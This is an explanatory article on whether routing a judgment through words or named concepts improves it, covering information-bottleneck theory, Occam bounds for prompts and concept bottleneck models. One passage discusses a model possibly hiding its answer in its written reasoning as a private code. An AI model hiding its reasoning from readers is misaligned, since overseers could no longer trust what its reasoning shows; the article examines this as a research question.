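# Natural language as an information bottleneck: does putting a judgment into words improve it?

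## What it means to route a judgment through language

A language bottleneck is a stage in a decision where all the information used for the decision must be expressed in words or in concepts that people have named. Machine-learning researchers have built such stages into image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models, partly so that people can read what a system relied on and partly in the hope that it will judge new cases better. Researchers disagree about whether using words will keep a system from relying on accidental patterns in its training data or make it lose information that good judgment needs.

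Suppose a foundation can fund one of two research proposals, both of which aim to catch false answers from a language model. Proposal A would train a detector on the model's internal signals. Proposal B would ask the model the same question many times and flag disagreement among the answers. The foundation has trained an AI model on its archive of earlier proposals and their results to pick the more promising of any two proposals.

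A model can choose between two proposals in several ways. It can read both and output only "A" or "B". It can score each proposal on named qualities, such as novelty and feasibility, and a simple formula can turn the scores into a verdict. It can summarize each proposal for a final step that uses only the summaries. It can apply a rule stated in words, such as "prefer the project that tests its riskiest assumption first". Or it can write out its reasoning with both proposals still available, then answer.

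Researchers already run similar exercises. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of published AI research ideas and trained a model to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. The company estimates that human researchers agree with that key 77% of the time. Outcomes can prove a hunch right even if nobody could have defended it beforehand. A researcher's preference has probably been through some argument already, so a model that judges in words may look better against preferences than against results.

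### Where the words sit

Scores and summaries both put a language bottleneck between the proposals and the decision. If the scoring form has no line for the strength of the planned comparisons, that strength can affect the decision only by influencing a score meant for something else, however obvious it is in the proposal. The summary is a case description, a text that summarizes one input and from which the decision on that input follows. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the idea to images, with a classifier that generates a text about an image and predicts the class from that text.

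The sentence about risky assumptions is a rule description, which states the learned rule or strategy itself, for use on many inputs. Whoever applies it may read both proposals in full, but everything the model learned from the archive has to fit into the sentence. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) built image classifiers this way in *Learning with Latent Language*. To learn a new concept from a few examples, their system searched for a fitting description and adjusted nothing else. A rule description therefore loses details of past experience, whereas a case description loses details of the case, so we can conclude little about one from an experiment on the other.

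In a strict language bottleneck, the proposals can affect the verdict only through a written text. Written reasoning with the proposals in view is not a bottleneck, because it leaves a bypass, a path by which the proposals can also affect the verdict directly.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, put both arrangements into one formula. Write x for the proposals, c for the named scores, z for any unnamed information that travels beside them, and y for the verdict. Then

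p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. Replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that does not depend on the proposals, and the bypass closes: only the scores now carry anything about A and B to the final step. Leave it open, and in the extreme case the verdict rests on z alone while the scores merely decorate the form.

A model can lose accuracy when it has to answer from a written explanation without seeing the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) measured this loss with explanations that people had written for commonsense questions. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and its explanation reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." On one version of the question set, a model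 that saw only the explanations and the answer choices got 68.6% right, while a model that also saw the questions got 80.8%. On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was about one point, probably because the annotators were told to write explanations that stood on their own. The models were small ones of their time. A larger model would guess better from the answer choices, but it could not recover what an explanation leaves out.

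Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, ran a similar comparison on reasoning that the model wrote. They trained one version to answer from its reasoning alone and another to answer from both the reasoning and the question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reasoning-only version scored 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for the other. It scored 13 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but slightly higher on a set of science questions. The bottleneck's effect on accuracy evidently depends on how much of the question a short text can hold.

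Even a strict bottleneck limits only what reaches the final step, not what the writer of the text looked at. If the foundation's model has learned to favor famous laboratories, it can write "highly promising" in one summary and "somewhat speculative" in the other, and the final judgment will reflect that preference. Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could in principle work out the answer first and hide it in the text. They argue that their training discourages this, and they found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could also use the reasoning, which would be unlikely if it were a private code.

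The classical theory of information bottlenecks measures how much a text reveals about the answer. *Reasoning as Compression* considers the case with a bypass, where the answering step also sees the question. The measure must then be how much the text adds about the answer for a reader who already knows the question, which may be nothing even if the text is full of correct statements.

 

*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) replaces I(Z; Y), the information that the reasoning Z carries about the answer Y, with I(Z; Y | X), the information that Z carries about Y once the question X is known.

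### Accidental patterns and the tests that expose them

Regularization is any restriction or pressure in training that lowers the fit to accidental patterns, in the hope of doing better on new cases. A language bottleneck is one candidate. Words can also regularize more gently. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, had a language model compare an agent's best and worst attempts at a task and write down a rule. In further training, the agent's updates favored the action a with the highest value of

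Q(s, a) + λ log π(a | s),

where Q is the agent's own estimate of the reward that follows from action a in situation s, π is the probability of that action under the rule, and λ sets how hard the rule presses. Experience still reaches the decision through Q, so despite the paper's title the words have a bypass. Srivastava and colleagues count this as a strength, since a driver's reflexes, for instance, do not fit into a sentence.

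Whether any of this works depends on the test. Suppose that winning proposals in the foundation's archive happened to be longer. An in-distribution test draws its cases from the same source as the training cases, for example by holding back some of the foundation's old pairs. Longer proposals win there too, so a model that counts pages scores well. An out-of-distribution test draws its cases from a different source, perhaps another field or funder, where length may not predict which proposal wins. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like counting pages a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

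Flukes confined to the training pairs fail on the held-back ones, and with five or ten training examples there are many of them. Patterns that run through the whole archive still work on the held-back pairs and fail only on data from elsewhere. A bottleneck that removes an archive-wide pattern should therefore lower the in-distribution score, so a drop in that score doesn't prove that putting the judgment into words made it worse. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained on comparisons from language-processing research and also tested on fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. Wen and colleagues tested particular cues by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas and checking whether their model's accuracy fell.

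### The case for words and the case against

The argument for putting a judgment into words is that language makes useful distinctions easy to express. Andreas and colleagues point out that "left of the circle" is a simple phrase, while the mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column takes effort to express. People have coined short expressions for distinctions that proved repeatedly useful. A learner that must choose among short sentences will therefore tend to choose reusable distinctions, and it will have trouble expressing a pattern that appears by chance in five examples. Jang (2021), in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, goes further and holds that the structure of language is the structure of generalization. For example, someone who knows green grass and red apples can understand "red grass" without having seen any.

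This argument doesn't apply to accidental cues that are easy to put into words, such as length, recency and a famous laboratory's name. A language bottleneck screens out only the cues that nobody can state. It still offers some protection against the others, because a person who reads the rule "prefer the famous laboratory" can remove it.

The argument against putting judgments into words starts with things nobody has managed to put into words. Jang concedes that no one can write down a precise definition of a picture of a cat, and that the best definition available is a network trained on human labels. Debot and Marra likewise note that lists of named concepts rarely capture everything a prediction needs in practice. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, produces games with features that are absent from human games, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge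 Gap* (2023). The researchers used puzzles to convey its concepts to four leading grandmasters because no shared vocabulary existed. But vocabulary can grow, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes new words for machine concepts, much as chess players once needed "fork" and "pin".

Research may hold unnamed patterns too. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that language models, which can take in countless papers, may discover subtle patterns that people find hard to identify. But the archive alone can't distinguish a real unnamed pattern from an accidental one, because both raise accuracy. A language bottleneck discards both. Which loss is larger has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between chess, where the rules never change, and research, where the methods do.

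AI systems trained on research outcomes can generate hundreds of ideas, far more than anyone can test, so someone or something has to choose among them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models fall well short of human research communities in taste, meaning judgment about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. In safety research, the choice is also hard to check afterwards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes many safety research tasks as fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear evaluation criteria and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. A foundation that cannot wait for a decisive result has good reason to demand a justification with every verdict. This does no harm if putting a judgment into words improves it, but if it makes the judgment worse, the foundation will get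 readable reasons for worse choices, and a persuasive justification may hide the problem. Another difficulty, according to Mule and colleagues, is that the explanation for why one method beat another often consists of insights that researchers gained only after seeing the results.

### Four possible causes of a gain

Suppose the foundation's model picks more winners when it writes summaries first. The gain could come from restricting the information, adding knowledge, using extra computation or changing the training method. Only the effect of restricting information bears directly on the bottleneck argument.

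Restriction means that the summaries helped by leaving out something harmful, such as the length of the proposals. A natural test is to give the final step the full proposals along with the summaries. If the gain remains, restriction probably did not produce it.

Added knowledge comes from people or from earlier training. The person who put "feasibility" on the scoring form added a view about what matters in research, and annotators who fill in the form add more. A pretrained language model adds what it learned from its training text. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) separates this knowledge from the words. When the researchers replaced a pretrained model's verbal inputs with integer codes, the model could still generalize to new combinations of tasks, although such codes may require more training data.

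A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or word fragment) that it reads or writes, so a longer text gives it more computation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced controls for this. In one, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, and in another it wrote the reasoning after the answer, too late to help. *Think Fast* (2026) gave frontier models up to 1,000 counting numbers as extra tokens before an immediate answer and found practically no effect. That result counts against the idea that extra tokens help regardless of their content, but it does not rule out computation as a cause. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on some problems the useful tokens must build on one another over many steps, which a list of numbers supplied in advance cannot do. Partial sums in a column would meet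 that requirement as well as English sentences would.

A change in the training method is the easiest cause to overlook. Mule and colleagues trained their direct judge on labels alone, but trained their reasoning judge on a smaller set of written arguments and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, so comparing the two judges also compares two training methods. Even without retraining, a procedure that uses words can introduce a second change that goes unnoticed. Image classifiers that match pictures to text had appeared to benefit when a language model supplied descriptions of each class. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, averaged the scores over them in the same way, and got comparable accuracy. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the averaging. A foundation that takes the majority verdict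 over ten summaries of a proposal should therefore also take the direct model's majority verdict over ten reworded copies before it credits the summaries with any improvement.

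## What theory predicts about restricting a learner to words

Mathematical results bear on two of these four causes, restricted information and extra computation. The results on restriction come from information theory, which measures how much a text can reveal about an outcome, and from statistical learning theory, which bounds how much a rule's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training cases. Neither field deals specifically with English, so these results need some adapting before they apply to a judge that must work in words.

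### Keeping what predicts the answer

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a pair of proposals X and the winner Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. It is zero when the two are independent, and with logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits. If A and B win equally often, the identity of the winner amounts to one bit. A judge that picks the winner 77% of the time, whichever proposal that is, supplies only about 0.22 of that bit.

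Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked what a good summary should keep. A transcript of speech holds far less information than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it loses nothing about the words. Someone who wants to identify the speaker, however, needs what the transcript leaves out. Their method therefore takes the relevant variable Y as given and looks for a code Z of the input X that minimizes

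I(Z; X) − β I(Z; Y).

I(Z; X) measures how much information the code keeps about the input, and I(Z; Y) measures how much it keeps about the answer. The best code balances a low I(Z; X) against a high I(Z; Y), and β sets the weight on I(Z; Y). At β = 0 the best code gives every input the same codeword, and as β grows it preserves finer detail. At intermediate values, it groups inputs by the outcomes they predict. Two pairs of proposals in which A has a 70% chance of winning could share a codeword, even if one pair concerns lie detectors and the other test design.

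These codewords are arbitrary labels chosen to suit Y. English wasn't designed for the foundation's question, so a summary in English may keep the laboratory's name and drop the strength of the planned comparisons. Tishby and his coauthors also assume that the true relation between X and Y is known and set aside the problem of estimating it from a sample. Their objective defines a good summary, but it doesn't show that a learner with a limited archive would judge better by using one.

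### No summary adds information

If someone writes a summary Z from the proposals X alone, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A judge who knew exactly how proposals relate to outcomes would never do worse with the full text of a proposal than with a summary of it, because the judge could write the summary from the full text. This is the data-processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) applies to the bottleneck setting.

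A true bottleneck can help only a judge who falls short of that ideal. The foundation's model has to learn from a limited archive, and a summary may make the right decision rule easier to find. The model's computation is also limited, and a summarizer may do some that the final step could not. The inequality doesn't account for this limit. Under it, an encrypted proposal is as informative as the original, though few judges could use it. The inequality also applies to a pretrained summarizer. Its knowledge helps it read the proposals, but unless it has already seen the results, its summary cannot contain more information about the winner than an ideal reader could get from the proposals.

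The loss from restricting a learner to words can be permanent. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The true severity lies anywhere between 0 and 1, so each number on the scale covers a tenth of the range, and a doctor who hears only the number can do no better than guess the midpoint. The average loss, measured as the divergence between the ideal prediction and the actual one, is at least 1/(2400σ²), where σ is the biological uncertainty that would remain even if the doctor knew the severity exactly. Neither data from more patients nor a larger model would lower this minimum.

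But a floor above zero may still be very low. It is about 0.04 nats with σ = 0.1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and below 0.005 nats with σ = 0.3, so ten rough labels lose very little information when the outcome is noisy. Research outcomes are surely noisy, so the foundation might lose almost no information by scoring feasibility coarsely, though it could lose a great deal if its form had no line for feasibility.

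### When discarding information reduces error

The possible benefit of a bottleneck shows up in the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new cases and its average loss on the training cases. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, split a network into an encoder, which turns the input X into an internal representation Z, and a remaining part, which decides from Z. They proved that if the encoder does not depend on the n training cases, the gap is, with high probability, at most on the order of

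√( (I(X; Z | Y) + 1) / n ).

Here I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z keeps about the input beyond what Z reveals about the answer. An earlier conjecture had 2 to the power of I(X; Z) in the numerator. If the information term is ten bits in each formula, the numerator is 1,024 in the conjecture and 11 here.

The condition on the encoder is easy to miss, and other researchers had already found a counterexample to the conjecture for encoders that learn from the same training cases. Suppose the foundation trains its summarizer on the archive, and the summarizer memorizes the results. It writes "promising" for every past winner, "doubtful" for every past loser, and one of the two words at random for anything new. These summaries carry very little information, and the judge scores perfectly on the archive but does no better than chance on new pairs. To cover such cases, Kawaguchi and his coauthors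 add a term to the numerator for the information the encoder absorbed from the training set. A ready-made summarizer built without the archive doesn't need this term.

They also trained 540 image classifiers and compared estimates of these quantities with the measured gap in loss. The gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the superfluous information in the representation and 0.85 with the sum of both terms. The rank correlations were nearly equal, at 0.85 for a measure of the representation alone and 0.86 for the best combined measure. The networks differed in architecture and training settings, so the correlations cannot establish that compression made any of them generalize better.

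Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first fit their training data and then compress their inputs, and some researchers attributed the networks' success on new data to this compression. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues challenged that explanation in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). They reran the experiment and saw both phases in networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends. When they switched to ReLU units, which are common in practice and whose output has no upper limit, the compression phase disappeared. In linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly, they found good generalization without compression.

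Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure compression. A deterministic network with continuous activity generally keeps infinite information about its input, so researchers sort the activity into bins to get a finite number. The network doesn't do this sorting, so two networks that compute the same function can get different compression scores.

The two papers are compatible, because Kawaguchi et al. claim only that limiting information is one way to control the gap, and they say explicitly that it isn't necessary. Saxe et al. did find that hidden layers lost information about inputs irrelevant to the task, but this happened while the layers were fitting the data, not in a later phase. A language bottleneck also avoids the worst of the measurement problem, since text is already discrete. An experimenter can impose or remove the bottleneck and measure how the errors change.

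### What a rule costs by the word

Rule descriptions allow a more concrete calculation, because one can assign a probability to every possible sentence. Choose these prior probabilities P(d) before looking at the archive, so that over all texts d they sum to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training cases, every text satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(d)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

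Statisticians call this an Occam bound, because the penalty is smaller for rules that were simple or probable in advance. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the special case in which all texts are equally likely, and a similar bound in which a language model supplies the prior.

For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). A learner that searches through many rules is more likely to find one whose training error is low by luck. To prove the bound despite this, we give each text d a share δP(d) of the total allowed failure probability δ, and choose ε for that text so that exp(−2nε²) equals its share. Solving for ε gives the penalty in the formula. The shares add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for whichever text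 the learner chooses, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a rule of 20 words and δ = 0.05, if each word is equally likely to be any of 10,000, ln(1/P(d)) is 20 × ln 10,000, or about 184 nats, and ln(1/δ) adds 3 more. If P comes from a language model, which gives sensible sentences a much higher probability than random strings, ln(1/P(d)) might be only 2 nats a word, or 40 in all.

| Prior for the 20-word rule | Penalty with 100 pairs | Penalty with 6,000 pairs |
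|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equally likely words | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Language model, 4 nats a word | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Language model, 2 nats a word | 0.46 | 0.06 |

With 6,000 pairs and the prior that gives the shortest encoding, 2 nats a word, a rule that is wrong on 25% of the archive is wrong on at most 31% of new pairs from the same source. With 100 pairs, even a rule that made no mistakes in training could be wrong on 46% of new pairs, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The figure of 2 nats a word is optimistic, since the prompts scored with a language model in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) work out at roughly 3 to 7 nats a word.

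The proof does not require the text to mean anything. The guarantee would be the same for a short computer program or a string of nonsense syllables with the same prior probability. English supplies the prior, which gives useful distinctions high probability if Andreas and colleagues are right. The model that reads the rule also contributes. To apply "prefer the project that tests its riskiest assumption first", it must be able to recognize a risky assumption, and that ability does not loosen the bound as long as the model did not acquire it from the training cases.

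### When no sentence states the best rule

The Occam bound limits how much a learner overfits by searching among sentences, but it can't help if even the best sentence makes many mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the best rule anyone can state is wrong on 30% of pairs, while the best unrestricted judge, which can also use patterns that have no names, is wrong on 20%. Suppose also that with 100 training pairs, overfitting adds 5 points to the stated rule's error and 20 points to the unrestricted judge's. The stated rule then has the lower error, at 35% against 40%. If overfitting shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as the bounds suggest, then at 6,000 pairs it adds less than 1 point to the stated rule's error and less than 3 to the unrestricted judge's. The unrestricted judge now has the lower error, at about 23% against 31%. The same pattern holds whenever the restriction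 reduces overfitting but also excludes the best rule.

Mguni and his coauthors prove a general result about the part that data cannot remove. Take K equally likely tasks that are different enough that no single way of responding suits any two of them. Let s be the smallest average loss from treating two of the tasks alike, and let B be the number of nats about the task that reach the system doing the work. The expected loss then stays above

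s × [ 1 − (B + ln 2) / ln K ]

whenever that expression is positive. With 1,000 tasks and 3 nats, for example, the floor is about 47% of s, however large the model or its training set.

Mguni and colleagues conclude that language is a capacity-limited interface. The length of a text is rarely the limit, though. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10 to the power of 80 different sequences, far more than the number of rules a foundation might consider. But B includes only the information that the reader can extract. An experienced grant officer who recognizes doomed projects by a quality that nobody has named could write twenty pages and still fail to convey it. Examples might work better, as the chess researchers found when they taught grandmasters with puzzles.

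### Bounds for real prompts

Akinwande and his coauthors tested this kind of guarantee on image classifiers. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and gave it one text prompt for each class. CLIP then assigns each picture to the class whose prompt fits it best. The prompts describe the classification rule, and the model still receives the full picture. Some prompts were handwritten. The researchers built others by repeatedly adding whichever of 49,408 tokens most improved accuracy on the training set.

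On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6%, and the bound with a language-model prior was 31.9%. An earlier bound for networks with learned weights, whose prior was also chosen without using the data, was 93%. As the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the training and test accuracy of searched prompts fell together, whereas an ordinary deep network can memorize random labels.

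It is less clear that the guarantee comes from using language. When the search favored tokens to which the language model assigned high probability, the bounds tightened, but the prompts did not become much more coherent as English. Even the prior that assigned all tokens equal probability gave useful bounds on several datasets, so a small set of discrete options seems to have been enough. The guarantee also assumes that CLIP had not already learned from the images in the training set, which Akinwande and colleagues could not verify because CLIP's training data are not public.

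The researchers compared searched prompts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that puts continuous weights on CLIP's image features. They used only 20 images per class, a setting where the restriction to words should have been most likely to help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the prompts had a test error of 13.8% and the probe 3.8%. On the hundred-class version, the errors were 36.7% and 19.8%. The prompts did worse even though their error bounds were tighter, at about 63%, while the probe's were well above 100% and so guaranteed nothing. CLIP's features probably already separated the classes well, which left the probe little to learn and little room to overfit. A foundation that fine-tunes a strong pretrained model on its archive may be in the same position.

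Madras and his coauthors had a model write and revise instructions for detecting hate speech in online comments, using 150 to 300 labeled examples. When the search aimed only at training accuracy, it produced a question of about 30 words that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on the test examples. When the search aimed at a low bound on the error, it produced "Is this hate speech?", with errors of 13.1% and 11.2%. Regularization is supposed to have this effect, raising training error and lowering test error. But the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the improvement may be luck. The best bound, 47%, was also far above the actual error, and Madras and his coauthors do not consider it low enough to be useful.

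### Reasoning with the question in view

None of these arguments for restriction carries over to written reasoning with a bypass. If the final step sees both the proposals X and the reasoning Z, the information available to it is

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X).

When the model writes Z from the proposals alone, the last term is zero, so the reasoning neither helps nor hurts an ideal reader. The model may still ignore page counts because its reasoning directs its attention elsewhere, but nothing forces it to.

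The reasoning can still help a reader with limited computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it answers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the known results, nearly all of which place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Some problems appear to need more depth as the input grows. A person following five cups through a long series of swaps, for instance, has to know where the cups are before working out what the next swap does.

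Written reasoning removes the limit because the model can read its own earlier output. In the proofs, the generated tokens record the state and memory of a simulated computer. The network computes one step, writes down the result, and starts the next step from there. If it can generate any number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine this way, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

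Merrill and Sabharwal showed that under a more realistic limit, where the number of reasoning steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (summarized in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, 2026). Li and colleagues showed that reasoning lets a network with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

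These theorems show what a network could compute with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. How much they apply to judging research proposals depends on how much of the judgment requires steps that build on earlier ones. Checking whether a project's budget covers every stage of its plan takes a series of such steps. Recognizing that an idea resembles a dozen failed ones may take very few, so the theorems give little reason to expect that putting that judgment into words would improve it.

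### Predictions for experiments

If a language bottleneck works as regularization, its advantage should depend on the amount of training data. An experimenter can train a direct judge and a restricted judge on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and test both on new pairs from the same source. The restricted judge should do best relative to the direct one with 100 pairs. With 10,000, it should fall behind by roughly the accuracy that comes from information nobody could put into words. The CLIP results suggest that for strong pretrained models, the direct judge may already be ahead with 100 pairs. If the restricted judge instead kept a constant lead as the data grew, that would suggest another cause, such as added knowledge or computation.

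The bottleneck should also help on cases from a different source, but this prediction has weaker support. All the bounds for restricted learners assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. If long proposals won throughout the archive, the objective of Tishby and colleagues would keep length as a relevant feature. The prediction therefore also assumes that patterns that hold in a new source are easier to state than patterns that don't. An experimenter can check this by planting two false cues in the training pairs, one easy to name, such as a famous laboratory, and one hard to name, such as a slight shift in the frequencies of common words. A bottleneck should protect the judge only against the hard-to-name cue.

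The gain from written reasoning with a bypass should depend less on the number of training pairs than on the structure of the problem. It should increase with the number of steps that depend on one another, and it should appear even when training data are plentiful and the test cases come from the same source, which is where a bottleneck helps least.

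## Experiments that force classifiers through human-named concepts

If a language bottleneck works as regularization, it should help most when training data are scarce, and it should block cues that have no name. Researchers can check both predictions with image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts people have named, such as wing color, and then classifies the image from those predictions alone. It works like the foundation's scoring form, except that a neural network fills it in.

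### From picture to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that had become less accurate than end-to-end networks, which go straight from input to answer. They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept. During training, each picture x comes with a correct answer y and concept labels c. In use, the model receives only the picture. A function g turns the picture into concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a function f turns those scores into a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ).

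The two functions can learn in several ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g separately learns to predict them, so f doesn't encounter g's mistakes until the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, which lets f rely less on concepts that g often gets wrong. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimizing

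loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts,

where λ sets how closely the scores must match the labels. If λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Only joint training lets errors in the final answer reshape the concept scores.

The concept layer can pass on yes/no answers, such as "red wings: yes", or graded scores, such as 0.83. A graded score can help the final step by indicating uncertainty, for example when a wing is half hidden behind a branch, but it can also carry information unrelated to wings.

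### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to name the species in a photograph, using the CUB dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species and 112 yes/no attributes such as beak shape. The other was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. For comparison, they trained a standard model without concept labels. They also trained a model that had no bottleneck but used the concepts as an auxiliary target, meaning it had to predict them during training but not when used.

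| Model | Knee grade, typical error (RMSE) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as auxiliary target | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the best bottleneck models beat the standard model by 0.023. The auxiliary-target model achieved about 70% of that gain without any restriction, and its margin of error overlaps with theirs. On the bird task, the auxiliary-target model beat every other model, while all the bottleneck models did worse than the standard one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the knowledge in the concept labels. The restriction added little or nothing on the knee task and probably reduced accuracy on the bird task.

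The bottleneck looks better in the test with less data. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model did about as well as the standard model did with all of them. But each X-ray gave the sequential model ten concept labels as well as a grade, so it learned from 2.75 times as many labels as the standard model. Koh and colleagues left the auxiliary-target model out of this test because a user can't change its verdict by correcting its concepts, so we can't tell whether the extra labels would have helped as much without a bottleneck. On the birds, the joint model did slightly better than the standard one when data were scarce.

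Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose that k concepts depend linearly on d input measurements, that the answer depends linearly on the concepts, and that both relations include some noise. As the number of training cases grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck (its error beyond what noise makes unavoidable), divided by that of a standard model, is at most

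[ (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C² ] / [ σ_Y² + σ_C² ],

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the answer and σ_C² that in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 measurements and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. The bottleneck helps here because it learns from cleaner labels and because f has only ten inputs to weigh. But the calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, so the form has no missing lines.

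That assumption fits the knee task unusually well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the labels are largely based on the named concepts. Bird species are not defined by 112 attributes visible in a photograph, so the assumption fits them less well.

### How a score can contain more than its name

Suppose a classifier must tell cardinals, summer tanagers, crows and ravens apart, and its only concept is "red wings". It gives cardinals a score of 0.90, tanagers 0.95, ravens 0.10 and crows 0.05. With a cutoff at 0.5, all its answers about wing color are correct. But the classifier's final step can also identify the species from the exact score. If we round the scores to yes or no, the classifier can no longer tell a cardinal from a tanager.

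Leakage occurs when concept scores or words carry information about the answer that isn't part of their stated meaning. For example, a summary leaks information if it calls a proposal "highly promising" because the proposal comes from a famous laboratory.

Joint training encourages leakage because the loss on the answer rewards any useful difference between scores. Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this in their knee X-ray experiments. When they replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with the true values, the error of their bottleneck models fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they did the same with a joint model trained with a very small λ, which gave the concept labels little influence, the error rose slightly. The model's final step evidently relied on the scores to represent something other than the concepts they were named after.

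In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the flaw is in the training objective. Training a score to predict wing color ensures that it contains that information, but doesn't remove any other information. A score could encode the entire picture and still predict its concept perfectly. The title is too strong for models that pass on only yes/no answers, because Almudévar and colleagues say these models do impose an ad hoc bottleneck.

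Their remedy is to penalize any information a score carries about the picture beyond its concept. For a yes/no concept, training pulls the score toward +3 when the label is yes and toward −3 when it is no. In the example above, cardinals and tanagers would get nearly the same score, since both have red wings.

Even this can't prevent leakage if the labels identify the answer. Eight yes/no questions allow 256 sets of answers, enough to give each of 200 species its own set, and the bird classifiers use 112 questions.

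### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The labels for the bird photographs do identify the species. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) contrasts this with the knee data, where two X-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels. Some bird photographs have labels for body parts that aren't visible. For an experiment with human participants, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) excluded pictures in which the bird faced away from the camera or something hid its chest.

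A model can therefore identify the species and derive all 112 answers from it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters using the original labels, which describe what one annotator saw in each picture. These agreed with the species-wide labels only about 82% of the time. The audited classifiers matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the time, so they must often have predicted features that were typical of the species but not marked by the annotator.

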